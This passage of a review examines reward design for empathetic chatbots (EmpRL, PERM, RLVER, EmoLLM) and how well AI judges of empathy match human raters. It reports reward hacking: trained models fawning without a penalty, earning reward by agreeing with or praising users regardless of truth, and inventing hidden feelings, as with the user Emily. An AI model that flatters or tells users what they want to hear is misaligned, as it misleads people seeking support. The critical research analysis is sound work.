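A reply therefore gets no reward for being more empathetic than the human one. Suppose a crowdworker answered the woman who failed her driving test with "I'm sorry to hear that". This reply is common in EmpatheticDialogues and contains no interpretation or exploration. Reply A is strong on both, so its reward would be close to zero.

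Ma and colleagues trained EmpRL from T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, using PPO. Their measure of how closely a reply's level of empathy matches a crowdworker's rose from 65.7 after ordinary fine-tuning to 69.4, but the same classifiers supplied the reward and computed this measure. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored only 64.8 on it. Yet three graduate students from the research team, who didn't know which model had written which reply, rated ChatGPT's replies the most empathetic, at 4.19 out of 5, against 3.73 for EmpRL and 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Matching a crowdworker's level of empathy evidently isn't the same as writing a reply that readers find empathetic. The students did not rate the same T5 model without reinforcement learning, so their ratings can't show how much the reward contributed.

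### PERM: three rubrics and a penalty

PERM, published in January 2026, uses a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of the classifiers, and written rubrics instead of the human reply. The rubrics follow the three steps of the empathy cycle. Before replying, the policy writes an analysis of the person's situation and feelings, so the judge can grade understanding as well as wording.

| Score | What the judge grades | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
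|---|---|---|---|
| Resonation | The analysis | Contradicts the facts or invents an emotion | Explains why the event matters to this person's values or identity |
| Expression | The reply | Robotic or list-like | Precise, memorable wording that suits the person |
| Reception | The reply, from the user's side | Intrusive or dismissive, so the user stops talking | The user feels moved, grateful and eager to continue |
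| Bystander | The reply, ignoring its emotional effect | Vague, padded or inaccurate | Direct, concise and accurate |

The first three scores run from 1 to 5, and stock phrases such as "It is understandable to feel..." earn only a 2 for expression or reception. The bystander score adds up five grades of 0 to 20, for usefulness, clarity, efficiency, neutrality and accuracy. *PERM* rescales all four scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them as

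$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}, \qquad r = r_{\text{emp}} + \lambda\,(b - 1)$$

where b is the bystander score and λ, set to 0.5, controls how much a poor one costs. A perfect bystander score adds nothing to the reward, and anything lower subtracts from it.

The first formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Suppose a reply to the woman with the driving test scores 1.0 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and 0.4 for reception, perhaps because it names her humiliation so bluntly that the judge expects her to feel exposed. The harmonic mean is 0.63, compared with an ordinary average of 0.73. Raising reception by 0.2 would add 0.13 to the harmonic mean, while raising expression by 0.2 would add less than 0.04, so training rewards improving the weakest score most. If the bystander score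 is 0.6, the penalty is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the final reward is 0.43.

This design also suits GRPO because, with three five-point grades and a score out of 100, the replies in a group should rarely all get the same reward.

Some details of the rubrics are questionable. The top reception grade requires that the user want to keep talking, and the judge's prompt includes a check for "a strong desire to reply and share more". This measures engagement, but the woman might be better off with a reply that leads her to put the phone down and tell her brother to stop. The expression score is also inconsistent. The formula applies it to the reply, but the prompt printed in the paper supplies only the analysis. This may be a slip in the appendix, but if the training code does the same, the score never covered the words a user would read.

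*PERM* trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, after GPT-4o added a short persona and a fuller description of the situation to each. Training took less than six hours on four GPUs and cost under $30 in GPT fees.

### What PERM's reward achieved

The main test was EQ-Bench3, which gives a model difficult social situations and uses a language model to grade its answers. The lower rows of the table show the results of removing one part of the reward at a time.

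| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Overall (0–100) | Warmth (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 10.4 |
| Imitating the human replies | 38.2 | 5.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 | 11.2 |
| Reward from a general reward model | 62.3 | 11.6 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 |
| PERM without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 |
| PERM without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 |

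PERM's gain is 10.8% over the untrained model and about 7% over the general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which is a fairer comparison. The paper's abstract presents the 10.8% gain as a lead of over 10% on the best existing methods. The gain is smaller for models that start out stronger. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.8 to 63.3, and Qwen3 4B only from 83.1 to 85.7.

Resonation contributes the most to the score, which falls to that of the general reward model without it. This may be partly because some of the test's scenarios explicitly require an analysis. In one, a parent wants a teenage son to do the dishes, and the model has to describe what each of them is thinking and feeling before deciding what to do. A model that has practised writing such analyses has an advantage there that it may not have in ordinary conversation. Removing expression makes almost no difference, which could be because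 its judge may have read the wrong text, or because expression and reception overlap considerably.

Without the bystander penalty, the model became warmer, and its score for demonstrated empathy rose from 14.3 to 14.6. But its score for balancing understanding with practical guidance fell from 13.4 to 12.5, and its overall score also fell. The team observed that with little or no penalty, the model drifted into fawning replies that didn't help with the problem. The three empathy rubrics, though detailed, did not prevent this reward hacking on their own. The team also tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Warmth fell steadily from 13.0 to 12.5 as the weight increased, while the overall score stayed between 66.2 and 66.6, so the exact weight seems to matter little as long as there is some penalty.

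GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in these experiments, and a language model scored the responses on the benchmark. If language models share a preference for certain validating phrases, that preference would raise both the reward and the benchmark score.

The user study avoids this problem because its 68 participants, recruited online, had no part in the reward. They compared pairs of replies in shuffled order and judged which reply better grasped the person's emotions and tried to take care of them, and which would better resolve the situation. On empathy, PERM beat the untrained model in 62.5% of comparisons on EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. Against the model trained with the general reward model, PERM won 66.7% of comparisons on EQ-Bench3 but tied at 50% on EmpatheticDialogues, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

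That tie is a weak result for PERM, which was trained on EmpatheticDialogues. On everyday conversations, rubrics based on a psychological theory of empathy produced no measurable advantage in empathy over a general-purpose reward model. Participants did prefer PERM's replies there on the second question, by 61.1%. Because they were reading about someone else's situation, their answers concern expressed rather than perceived empathy.

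An example in *PERM* suggests a reason for caution about using an empathy score directly as the training reward. A user called Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The untrained model answers cheerfully. The PERM model tells her that such moments can be "a little bittersweet", suggests candles, books and music, and assures her at some length that she deserves this peace. *PERM* presents this as the deeper reply because it picks up the fatigue behind a "rare" quiet moment. But the word "rare" appears in the scenario description, not in Emily's message, and she doesn't mention being tired. The resonation rubric gives high marks for identifying hidden feelings, so training on it can encourage a policy to attribute such feelings to users whether or not they have them.

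### RLVER: the mood of a simulated user

PERM scores one reply to one opening message. In a real conversation, a supporter can recover from a clumsy first reply or spoil a good one with hasty advice. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewarded whole conversations. A language model played a person in distress, and the reward was based on that simulated user's mood at the end.

The simulator, SAGE, comes from earlier work by an overlapping team, and DeepSeek-V3 plays the user. For each character, a language model uses three lines of everyday talk and a few personality traits to generate a persona that includes a name, age, job, habits and way of speaking. It then writes a background story with the cause of the character's trouble, the people involved, the solutions that have already failed, and the kinds of reply that should improve or worsen their mood. Each character also has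 a hidden intention, which it may hint at but not reveal.

After each reply from the policy, the simulator works through a fixed sequence. It states what the reply was trying to convey, compares this with the hidden intention, describes the character's thoughts and then the character's feelings about the reply, and ends with a number from −10 to +10. The program adds this number to a running emotion score between 0 and 100. A second prompt then writes the character's next message in a tone that fits the new score. At 100 the character says thank you and leaves, and if the score drops to 0 the conversation ends in failure. Otherwise it continues to a limit of 10 turns (the appendix gives 8). The reward is the final score divided by 100:

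$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}, \qquad e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t$$

where e_t is the emotion score after turn t, Δ_t is the change at that turn, and T is the last turn.

Suppose the woman with the driving test starts at 50, and her hidden intention is to have someone share her sense of humiliation. "That sounds humiliating" raises the score by 8 points, and a good question raises it by 5. A list of driving schools then lowers it by 6, and a warm apology for rushing ahead raises it by 4. She finishes at 61, so the conversation gets a reward of 0.61. If her hidden intention had been to get practical help, the same list might have raised the score.

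This dependence on the character is a sensible defence against reward hacking, because no single style pleases every character. The 500 training scenarios cover eight intentions in roughly equal numbers. Some characters want to vent, some want advice, and 132 want a critical analysis of the problem or help reflecting on their own part in it. But 66 want the other person to agree that they did nothing wrong, and 57 want sincere praise for what they did. In about a quarter of the scenarios, the policy therefore earns its reward by agreeing or praising, and the score does not depend on whether the character really was blameless.

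### Results with PPO and GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with both algorithms, each with and without private reasoning before every reply. They tested it on 100 new scenarios of the same eight kinds and on small talk, which was not in the training. Success means the simulated user reached the top score, and failure means the score ended below 10.

| Model | Support score | Success | Failure | Small-talk score |
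|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

Reasoning before replying helped with both PPO and GRPO. Models trained without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "You're not alone". Wang and colleagues conclude that PPO can reach higher scores while GRPO is steadier, but the evidence that PPO can score higher is weak. On a sample of 30 test scenarios that they tracked during training, GRPO peaked higher, at 83.8 compared with 79.7 for PPO.

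The best 7B model almost equals GPT-4o in the kind of conversation it trained on but trails it by nearly 19 points in small talk. Much of what it learned seems specific to distressed characters with a hidden wish. The training did little harm to other abilities, and the best model's mathematics score fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

The team also built a stricter simulated user, which reveals less and warms up only when a reply addresses its hidden goal. The ordinary simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses the point. On a standard set of supportive replies, the ordinary user reacted positively to 52% and the strict one to 33%. Training with the strict user gave much worse results. The PPO model with reasoning scored 66.4 after training with the strict user, against 79.2 with the ordinary one. Even when the strict user ran the test, the model trained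 with it scored lower, at 44.7 against 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, developers face a trade-off, because the same leniency that helps the model learn also rewards vague encouragement.

DeepSeek-V3 classified the strategies the policy used in each reply during training. Praise became more common, and "deep empathy" rose more than eightfold in the PPO model with reasoning. Advice stayed rare, but it began to improve the simulated user's mood. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move towards genuine empathy and note that longer replies do not explain the higher scores.

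Praise is another possible shortcut besides length. The deep empathy category includes recognizing a hidden need, agreeing with the person through self-disclosure, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, so part of the increase could consist of invented experiences. The training prompt may encourage them because it presents the conversation as a chat with a friend.

### In what sense is the score "verifiable"?

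The term comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has worked well in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a program compares the policy's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

RLVER's emotion score is verifiable in a weaker sense. Each change comes with written reasoning, so a developer can look up why the score fell at the third turn and check the explanation against the character's background. The background story also specifies which kinds of reply should please the character, which gives part of the judgement something like an answer key. But the simulator decides whether "That sounds humiliating" deserves 3 points or 8, and a language model wrote the background story.

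Wang and colleagues also call the score deterministic, meaning that the same conversation always produces the same number. With a language model, this holds only if the model version, prompt and sampling settings all stay fixed. Reproducible scores help with debugging and comparing training runs, but the score is still a model's estimate of how a person would feel, and it can be wrong in the same way every time. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 overestimates how much people like being told they did nothing wrong, rerunning it will repeat the error.

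*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for simulated environments more broadly. It surveys models that predict in text what will happen after an action, such as what a program will output or how a user will reply. It notes that running code is more reproducible than free-form prediction where a domain has precise rules, but that correctness in textual worlds is generally "subjective and semantic", with rarely a single right outcome. Few if any precise rules govern how a person reacts to being comforted.

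Showing that the score tracks real feelings would require data from real people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire. This is good evidence if people filled in the questionnaire after their own conversations, but much weaker if a model did. None of RLVER's main results comes from human raters, and by default DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and testing.

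*PERM* provides a useful outside check by testing the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, where it scored 61.8, up from 60.1 before training. Training had improved the model's score almost sixfold with one simulated user, but the gain was only 1.7 points out of 100 with a different judge and different tasks. The comparison comes from a competing team and is not entirely fair to RLVER, which trained for long conversations.

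### What each reward leaves out

| Method | What determines the reward | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EmpRL | One reply, compared with a human reply | Any empathy beyond the human's level; the effect on the person |
| PERM | A written analysis and one reply, graded by rubric | Everything after the first reply; whether the hidden feelings are real |
| RLVER | A simulated person's mood at the end of a conversation | Whether what pleased the person was true or good for them |

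PERM and RLVER differ most when a person wants agreement with a doubtful claim. Suppose the woman insists that the examiner was biased and wants the chatbot to agree. If RLVER's character is set up to want to be told that she is not at fault, the chatbot earns a higher reward for agreeing with her than for expressing doubt. PERM partly guards against this because its bystander prompt tells the judge to score neutrality and accuracy.

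The protection is limited, though. In an invented but plausible example, a careful reply scores 0.8 for resonation, 0.8 for expression, 0.6 for reception and 0.8 from the bystander, so its reward is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. A reply that takes her side might raise reception to 1.0 and lower the bystander score to 0.6, for a higher reward of 0.86 − 0.20 = 0.66. The bystander judge also has no evidence about what happened in the car, so it can mark down a careless claim but can't check whether it is true.

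Natural next steps would be to add PERM's penalty to RLVER's reward, or to have the simulated user look back on the conversation a week later. Both would still depend on a model's predictions.

### Rewarding the predicted effect of each reply

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that adds a check on individual turns within a longer conversation. The method is based on appraisal theory, the view that emotions arise from how people evaluate events against their goals and their ability to cope. Before replying, the model works through the facts of the situation, the user's needs, the user's likely appraisal of events, the resulting emotion and a strategy. In the driving-test example, the fact is a third failure and the need might be dignity in front of her brother. The appraisal is that the failure proves something about her, the emotion is shame, and the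 strategy is to acknowledge the shame before discussing lessons.

During training, a prompt then puts the same model in the user's place, and it predicts how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions. A separate judge model scores this prediction for plausibility and consistency with the context. A cold reply could score well here if the model convincingly predicted that it would hurt the user. The incentive to improve the user's mood comes from another reward, for the predicted course of the user's emotions over the whole conversation. Further rewards cover factual reliability and the quality of the reasoning, and a penalty discourages elaborate reasoning about simple questions.

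The model can also predict several steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues give a standard bound on the error from stopping after n steps:

$$\big|Q - Q^{(n)}\big| \le \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,R_{\max}$$

Q is the true long-run value of a reply, and Q^(n) is the value counted over n steps. R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.5 and R_max at 1, the bound falls from 1 at one step to 0.25 at three. But the theorem covers only the error from stopping early, not errors in prediction, which accumulate with every step. In the experiments, looking ahead up to three steps improved the results, and the gains diminished after that.

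Zhang and colleagues compared their method, EmoLLM, with versions of RLVER and PERM in their own simulator, starting from Qwen3 8B. On scenarios from EmpatheticDialogues, the untrained model succeeded in 88.7% of conversations, RLVER in 91.1%, PERM in 91.8% and EmoLLM in 92.1%. The differences are small, partly because the untrained model left little room for improvement. Ratings of empathic appropriateness, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed more: 3.84 for the untrained model, 4.10 for RLVER, 4.28 for PERM and 4.92 for EmoLLM. PERM scored slightly higher on the user's emotional state in technical support and medical consultations. EmoLLM had its largest lead in an unusual setting, conversations about academic peer review, where it succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for PERM.

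Removing the rewards for predicted effects lowered EmoLLM's success rate on EmpatheticDialogues to 87.2%, slightly below the untrained model's. Factual accuracy in medical conversations fell from 87.5% to 76.1% after the initial imitation stage, then rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of that recovery is unsurprising because the reward included factual reliability. They also acknowledge that language models produced most of the scores and that training used simulated users, so their results have the same weakness as RLVER's.

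## How closely do AI labels of empathy match human ones?

Every method above that uses an AI judge replaces a person's opinion of a reply with a model's, so its value depends on how well the two match. When models rate support conversations written by people, they agree with communication experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, and better than crowdworkers do. They are much less reliable at choosing between two competent replies that differ only slightly in empathy, and training depends heavily on such choices.

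### Whose judgement, and how to measure agreement

People might judge Reply A, which told the woman who failed her driving test "That sounds humiliating," in different ways. A crowdworker might go by a general impression, while a counsellor might check whether the reply names a feeling and invites her to say more. Both would be guessing how the reply affected her, which only she can report. An AI judge can agree with one of these people and not the others, so a claim that it "agrees with humans" means little unless we know which humans it was compared with.

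The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two raters label the same way, but it misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies empathetic. If they picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 replies, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 85 replies, kappa is only 0.17. For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

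Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If a judge scores every reply one point higher than a counsellor does, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. This constant difference is harmless in training, which mainly depends on the judge ranking replies to the same message correctly.

Empathy ratings have no objectively correct answers, so none of these measures has an obvious threshold for good agreement. If two experts reach a kappa of only 0.4 with each other, an AI judge that reaches 0.4 with each of them is doing as well as a third expert might. Studies therefore use agreement between humans as the baseline.

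### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, applied this standard to 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one side described a problem and a person offered support. Each dataset had its own rating questions.

| Dataset | Conversations | Questions |
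|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers about negative emotions | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post and one response | 3, one for each mechanism |
| Perceived Empathy | An account of a personal situation and one written response | 9, such as whether the response would make the person feel understood or cared for |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute live chats about a workplace problem | 6, such as whether the supporter encourages elaboration or dismisses emotions |

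Each of three experts answered all 21 questions and gave 1,050 ratings, for a total of 3,150. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave another 3,150 in total, and crowdworkers gave 2,844. All three experts belonged to the research team. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The models' ratings were similar enough that the team used Gemini's for the main analysis.

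The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Measured against the experts' median rating, Gemini's kappa was 0.60 and crowdworkers' was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowdworkers, but 0.33 matches the paper's own table.) Gemini tended to agree with the experts on questions where they agreed with each other, with some notable exceptions. The table shows a selection of questions, using the median kappa of the three expert pairs.

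| Question | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Empathy as a single question (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 |

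Questions about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter asked something or gave advice, were the easiest for both the experts and Gemini. The results in the last two rows are worrying for training. Many AI judges get a single broad instruction to rate empathy, and Gemini fell well short of the experts on a question of that kind. It did worst at recognising when a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, which a judge of empathy should penalise.

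Comparing 0.60 with 0.58 also makes Gemini look somewhat better than it is. Its prompt included three example conversations scored by experts. Its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, while the 0.58 comes from comparing individual experts in pairs. Of the 15 questions on which Gemini reached 0.58 or more, seven come from Perceived Empathy, where the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions overlapped so heavily that those eight measured nearly the same thing.

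Measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Kumar and colleagues compared one set of crowd ratings with expert ratings on whether a response would make someone feel accepted. Agreement scored 16 out of 100 when they counted only exact matches on the seven-point scale, and between 45 and 95 when they reduced the scale to two levels, depending on where they divided it.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different...", which the experts read as dismissing the problem. Four crowdworkers variously labelled it validating, encouraging, understanding and dismissive.

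I doubt that all of this gap is crowdworker error, though.

In one EPITOME conversation, a supporter tells a lonely person about reconnecting with an old friend. The crowdworker cited that line as a strong interpretation, while the experts found only a weak one. The crowdworker may have applied EPITOME's scheme more faithfully, because it counts sharing a similar experience as a strong interpretation, and the crowdworkers had practised using it while the experts had only a brief overview.

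The supporters in all 200 conversations were people. In training, an AI judge scores replies written by a model, often one closely related to the judge, so the agreement with human labels found on human writing may not carry over.

### Doctors, students and counselling transcripts

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on AI-written answers to questions about eye health from YouTube comments. Two language models rated each answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist, who was the study's first author, and a resident independently rated the same 640 answers. For empathy, kappa was 0.79 between the AI panel and the ophthalmologist, 0.74 between the panel and the resident, and 0.65 between the two doctors.

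Voting among several models reduces the effect of each model's quirks, which may be why the panel agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. The empathy scale was also easy to apply. Dismissive answers scored 1, neutral and respectful answers scored 2, and answers that explicitly acknowledged emotion or offered support scored 3, so telling a 2 from a 3 largely means spotting an emotional sentence. On completeness, which also had three levels, the panel agreed with the doctors less (kappas of 0.44 and 0.47) than the doctors agreed with each other (0.57).

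Bulla and colleagues used the scale only for evaluation, and they note that a score of 2 can be entirely appropriate for a factual question with no emotional cue. Using the scale as a training reward would cause trouble, because a policy could earn more by adding sympathy to every answer, including one about how long to use eye drops.

In psychotherapy transcripts, too, a model's agreement with people roughly follows people's agreement with each other. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score therapists' remarks on EPITOME's three mechanisms and on reflection, or whether the therapist restates or builds on what the client said. Trained students, not clinicians, rated 50 remarks for each component. The figures below are intraclass correlations, which, unlike ordinary correlations,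 also fall when one rater scores consistently higher than another.

| Component | Students with each other | GPT-4o-mini with students |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The students' figures are for the average of three raters, which is more reliable than one rater's scores. The standard conversion gives a single student's reliability as about 0.37 on emotional reactions, 0.52 on interpretations and 0.61 on explorations. The figure for interpretations is still well above the 0.29 among Kumar's experts. The texts and statistics differ, but the students had attended workshops on the definitions, which probably helped.

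Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts on five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Overall agreement with people ranged only from 0.71 to 0.80, although the most expensive model cost roughly ten times as much as the cheapest. The team concluded that prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model. The exception was recognising clients' emotions, where GPT-4o-mini scored below 0.5 on fear, anxiety and depression, and the team replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash. *PERM* relied on GPT-4o-mini to grade how well a policy understood a person's feelings, so this weakness may have affected its rewards.

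Older evidence is less favourable. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in healthcare, found that the judges match clinicians better on concrete criteria than on affective ones. In one study it covers, Diekmann and colleagues had five open models label 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' median label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 48.6% on empathy. The 97.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels were heavily skewed towards one category.

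Another study in the review, led by Li, compared model and expert ratings of 859 online counselling sessions. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation by about 24%. Even with those guidelines and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 reached a correlation of only 0.47 on the emotional bond between counsellor and client. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. The better result in ophthalmology may be partly due to newer models and a scale whose levels depend on visible wording.

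### What the recipient felt

Experts can agree with each other and still misjudge what the recipient felt. For six of the nine questions in Perceived Empathy, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the support. Median kappa with the recipients' ratings was 0.11 for experts and 0.33 for crowdworkers. The team cautions that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Even so, an AI judge that closely matches experts could predict perceived empathy poorly.

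Psychotherapy research has found a similar split between clients and observers, and an AI judge reading a transcript is in the observer's position. According to Chen and colleagues, clients' and observers' ratings of the therapeutic relationship are only weakly related, and clients' ratings are more strongly associated with improvement.

Researchers can test an AI judge of empathy without human ratings by looking at how clients respond to the therapist. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini, using 119,233 client turns from 37 clients. After therapist remarks that the model scored one standard deviation higher on empathy, clients disclosed slightly more about themselves, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression, by 0.12 standard deviations, and slightly less enjoyment.

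These associations are small, and they don't show that empathy caused the change, since therapists may respond more empathetically to clients who are already opening up. Still, they suggest a problem with rewards based on a simulated user's mood. If a good reply leads the woman with the driving test to admit that she feels worthless, she may sound sadder in her next message even though the conversation has started to help. RLVER's reward allows for this only if its simulator can distinguish a user who feels worse from one who now feels safe enough to say how bad she already felt.

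### Choosing between two replies to the same message

The comparisons so far mostly concern ratings of separate conversations, where a judge can do well by telling a warm exchange from a cold one. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the training task of picking the more empathetic of two replies to the same message.

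GPT-4o wrote two replies to each message. One acknowledged the person's feelings, and the other gave similar practical content at about the same length but in a detached tone. In one message, someone moving house has packed every fork and can't eat their takeaway. The empathetic reply acknowledges the frustration and ends "Don't be too hard on yourself." The detached one opens with "These things happen to everyone." Both suggest finding chopsticks or asking a neighbour. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a short neutral reply to each message.

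Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the median ratings determined which reply in a pair counted as more empathetic. The figures show how often each evaluator picked that reply.

| Evaluator | Empathetic or short neutral | Empathetic or detached, matched in content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 57% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Automatic warmth score | 12% | 51% | 31% |

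The overall figures of 78% and 80% therefore average nearly perfect agreement on an easy comparison with modest agreement on a hard one. Within the matched pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people on 71% of those about factual or reasoning questions and 50% of those about everyday life, such as grief, burnout or money worries. Developers most want an empathetic chatbot for these everyday conversations.

Because the test counts near-ties as disagreements, that 50% is not equivalent to chance. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the human ratings. Shi and colleagues observed that people apply very different standards, but they never showed the same participant both versions of a case, to prevent direct comparison. The detached reply can therefore score higher if a lenient person rates it and a strict person rates the empathetic one.

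According to the team, the language models struggle because surface features such as fluency, politeness and length can outweigh a small difference in empathy. But the team's own classifier, fine-tuned on human ratings, reached only 61% on the matched pairs, so the problem isn't limited to prompted judges.

The warmth score is an automatic measure that can fail badly. It uses the small language model GPT-2 to estimate how warm a text's language is, but it gave 0.153 to the reply "OK." and only 0.091 to a three-clause sympathetic reply that ended with an offer to listen. Short texts tend to score higher, which explains why the short neutral reply scored higher in most pairs. A policy trained on this score might learn to give very short replies.

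In GRPO, all the replies in a group come from the same policy, so they probably resemble the matched pairs more than the easy ones. PsyCoPref used varied models and required a minimum score gap, which made its pairs easier to judge and helps explain why therapists agreed with GPT-4o so often.

### Errors that lean one way

One possible source of consistent error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Kampman, Phang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Agent Dual Dialogue System to Support Mental Health Care Providers*, built an assistant that drafts replies for therapists and tested it with messages from a Singaporean mental health forum. People and GPT-4o both rated replies from four sources on seven items from a therapist-empathy scale.

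| Who wrote the reply | People's rating | GPT-4o's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.40 | 4.70 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 3.97 | 4.99 | +1.02 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.98 | 5.07 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.11 | 4.97 | −0.14 |

People rated GPT-4o's replies lowest, while GPT-4o rated the professionals' replies lowest. On average, it scored its own replies a full point higher than people did, and 1.8 points higher on warmth. This may be self-preference, but GPT-4o ranked Llama 3 70B first and gave all three models nearly the same score. It may instead have been unable to tell their replies apart, in which case the model people liked least would appear overrated. Having another developer's model rate the same replies could help separate the two explanations. The sample was also small, and people's preference for the professionals over GPT-4o was not statistically significant on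 any of the seven items.

AI judges may also have a broader bias towards machine-written text. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human versions. If the same happens with empathy, it would particularly affect comparisons between human and model replies.

Using several judges from different developers is a common remedy, and the review reports that such a panel matched people better than GPT-4 alone on question answering. But a panel helps only with errors that the judges don't share. In Kumar's comparison, the three models agreed with each other slightly more than the three experts did. The median Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters, was 0.60 for the models and 0.55 for the experts. Models from three companies evidently judge empathy in similar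 ways, and they may also make similar mistakes.

GPT-4o's ratings in the Singapore study also varied much less than people's. Their standard deviation for model-written replies was about 0.5, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for human ratings. Such narrow ratings can cause problems in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. Rewards of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 produce the same credits as rewards of 3, 5, 5 and 7, so a small difference that may be noise influences training as much as a large one.

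### Why good average agreement can still give a bad reward

A validation study measures agreement on a fixed sample of replies, but training then shifts the policy towards replies that the judge overrates.

Suppose one in every 100 of a policy's replies attributes to the user a hidden sorrow they never mentioned, as PERM's model did with Emily. The AI judge rates these replies 5, as perceptive, while people rate them 2, as presumptuous. Both give every other reply a 4, so they agree on 99% of replies, which would look excellent in any validation study.

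With β at 0.2, the best solution to the penalized objective favours a reply by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that scores a point lower. Presumptuous replies grow from 1% of the total to 60%. The judge's average score rises from 4.01 to 4.60, while people's average rating falls from 3.98 to 2.80. The judge and people then agree on only 40% of replies.

Training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, but it moves toward it. A judge that mislabels 30% of pairs at random would score far worse in validation but, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest, could still train the better model.

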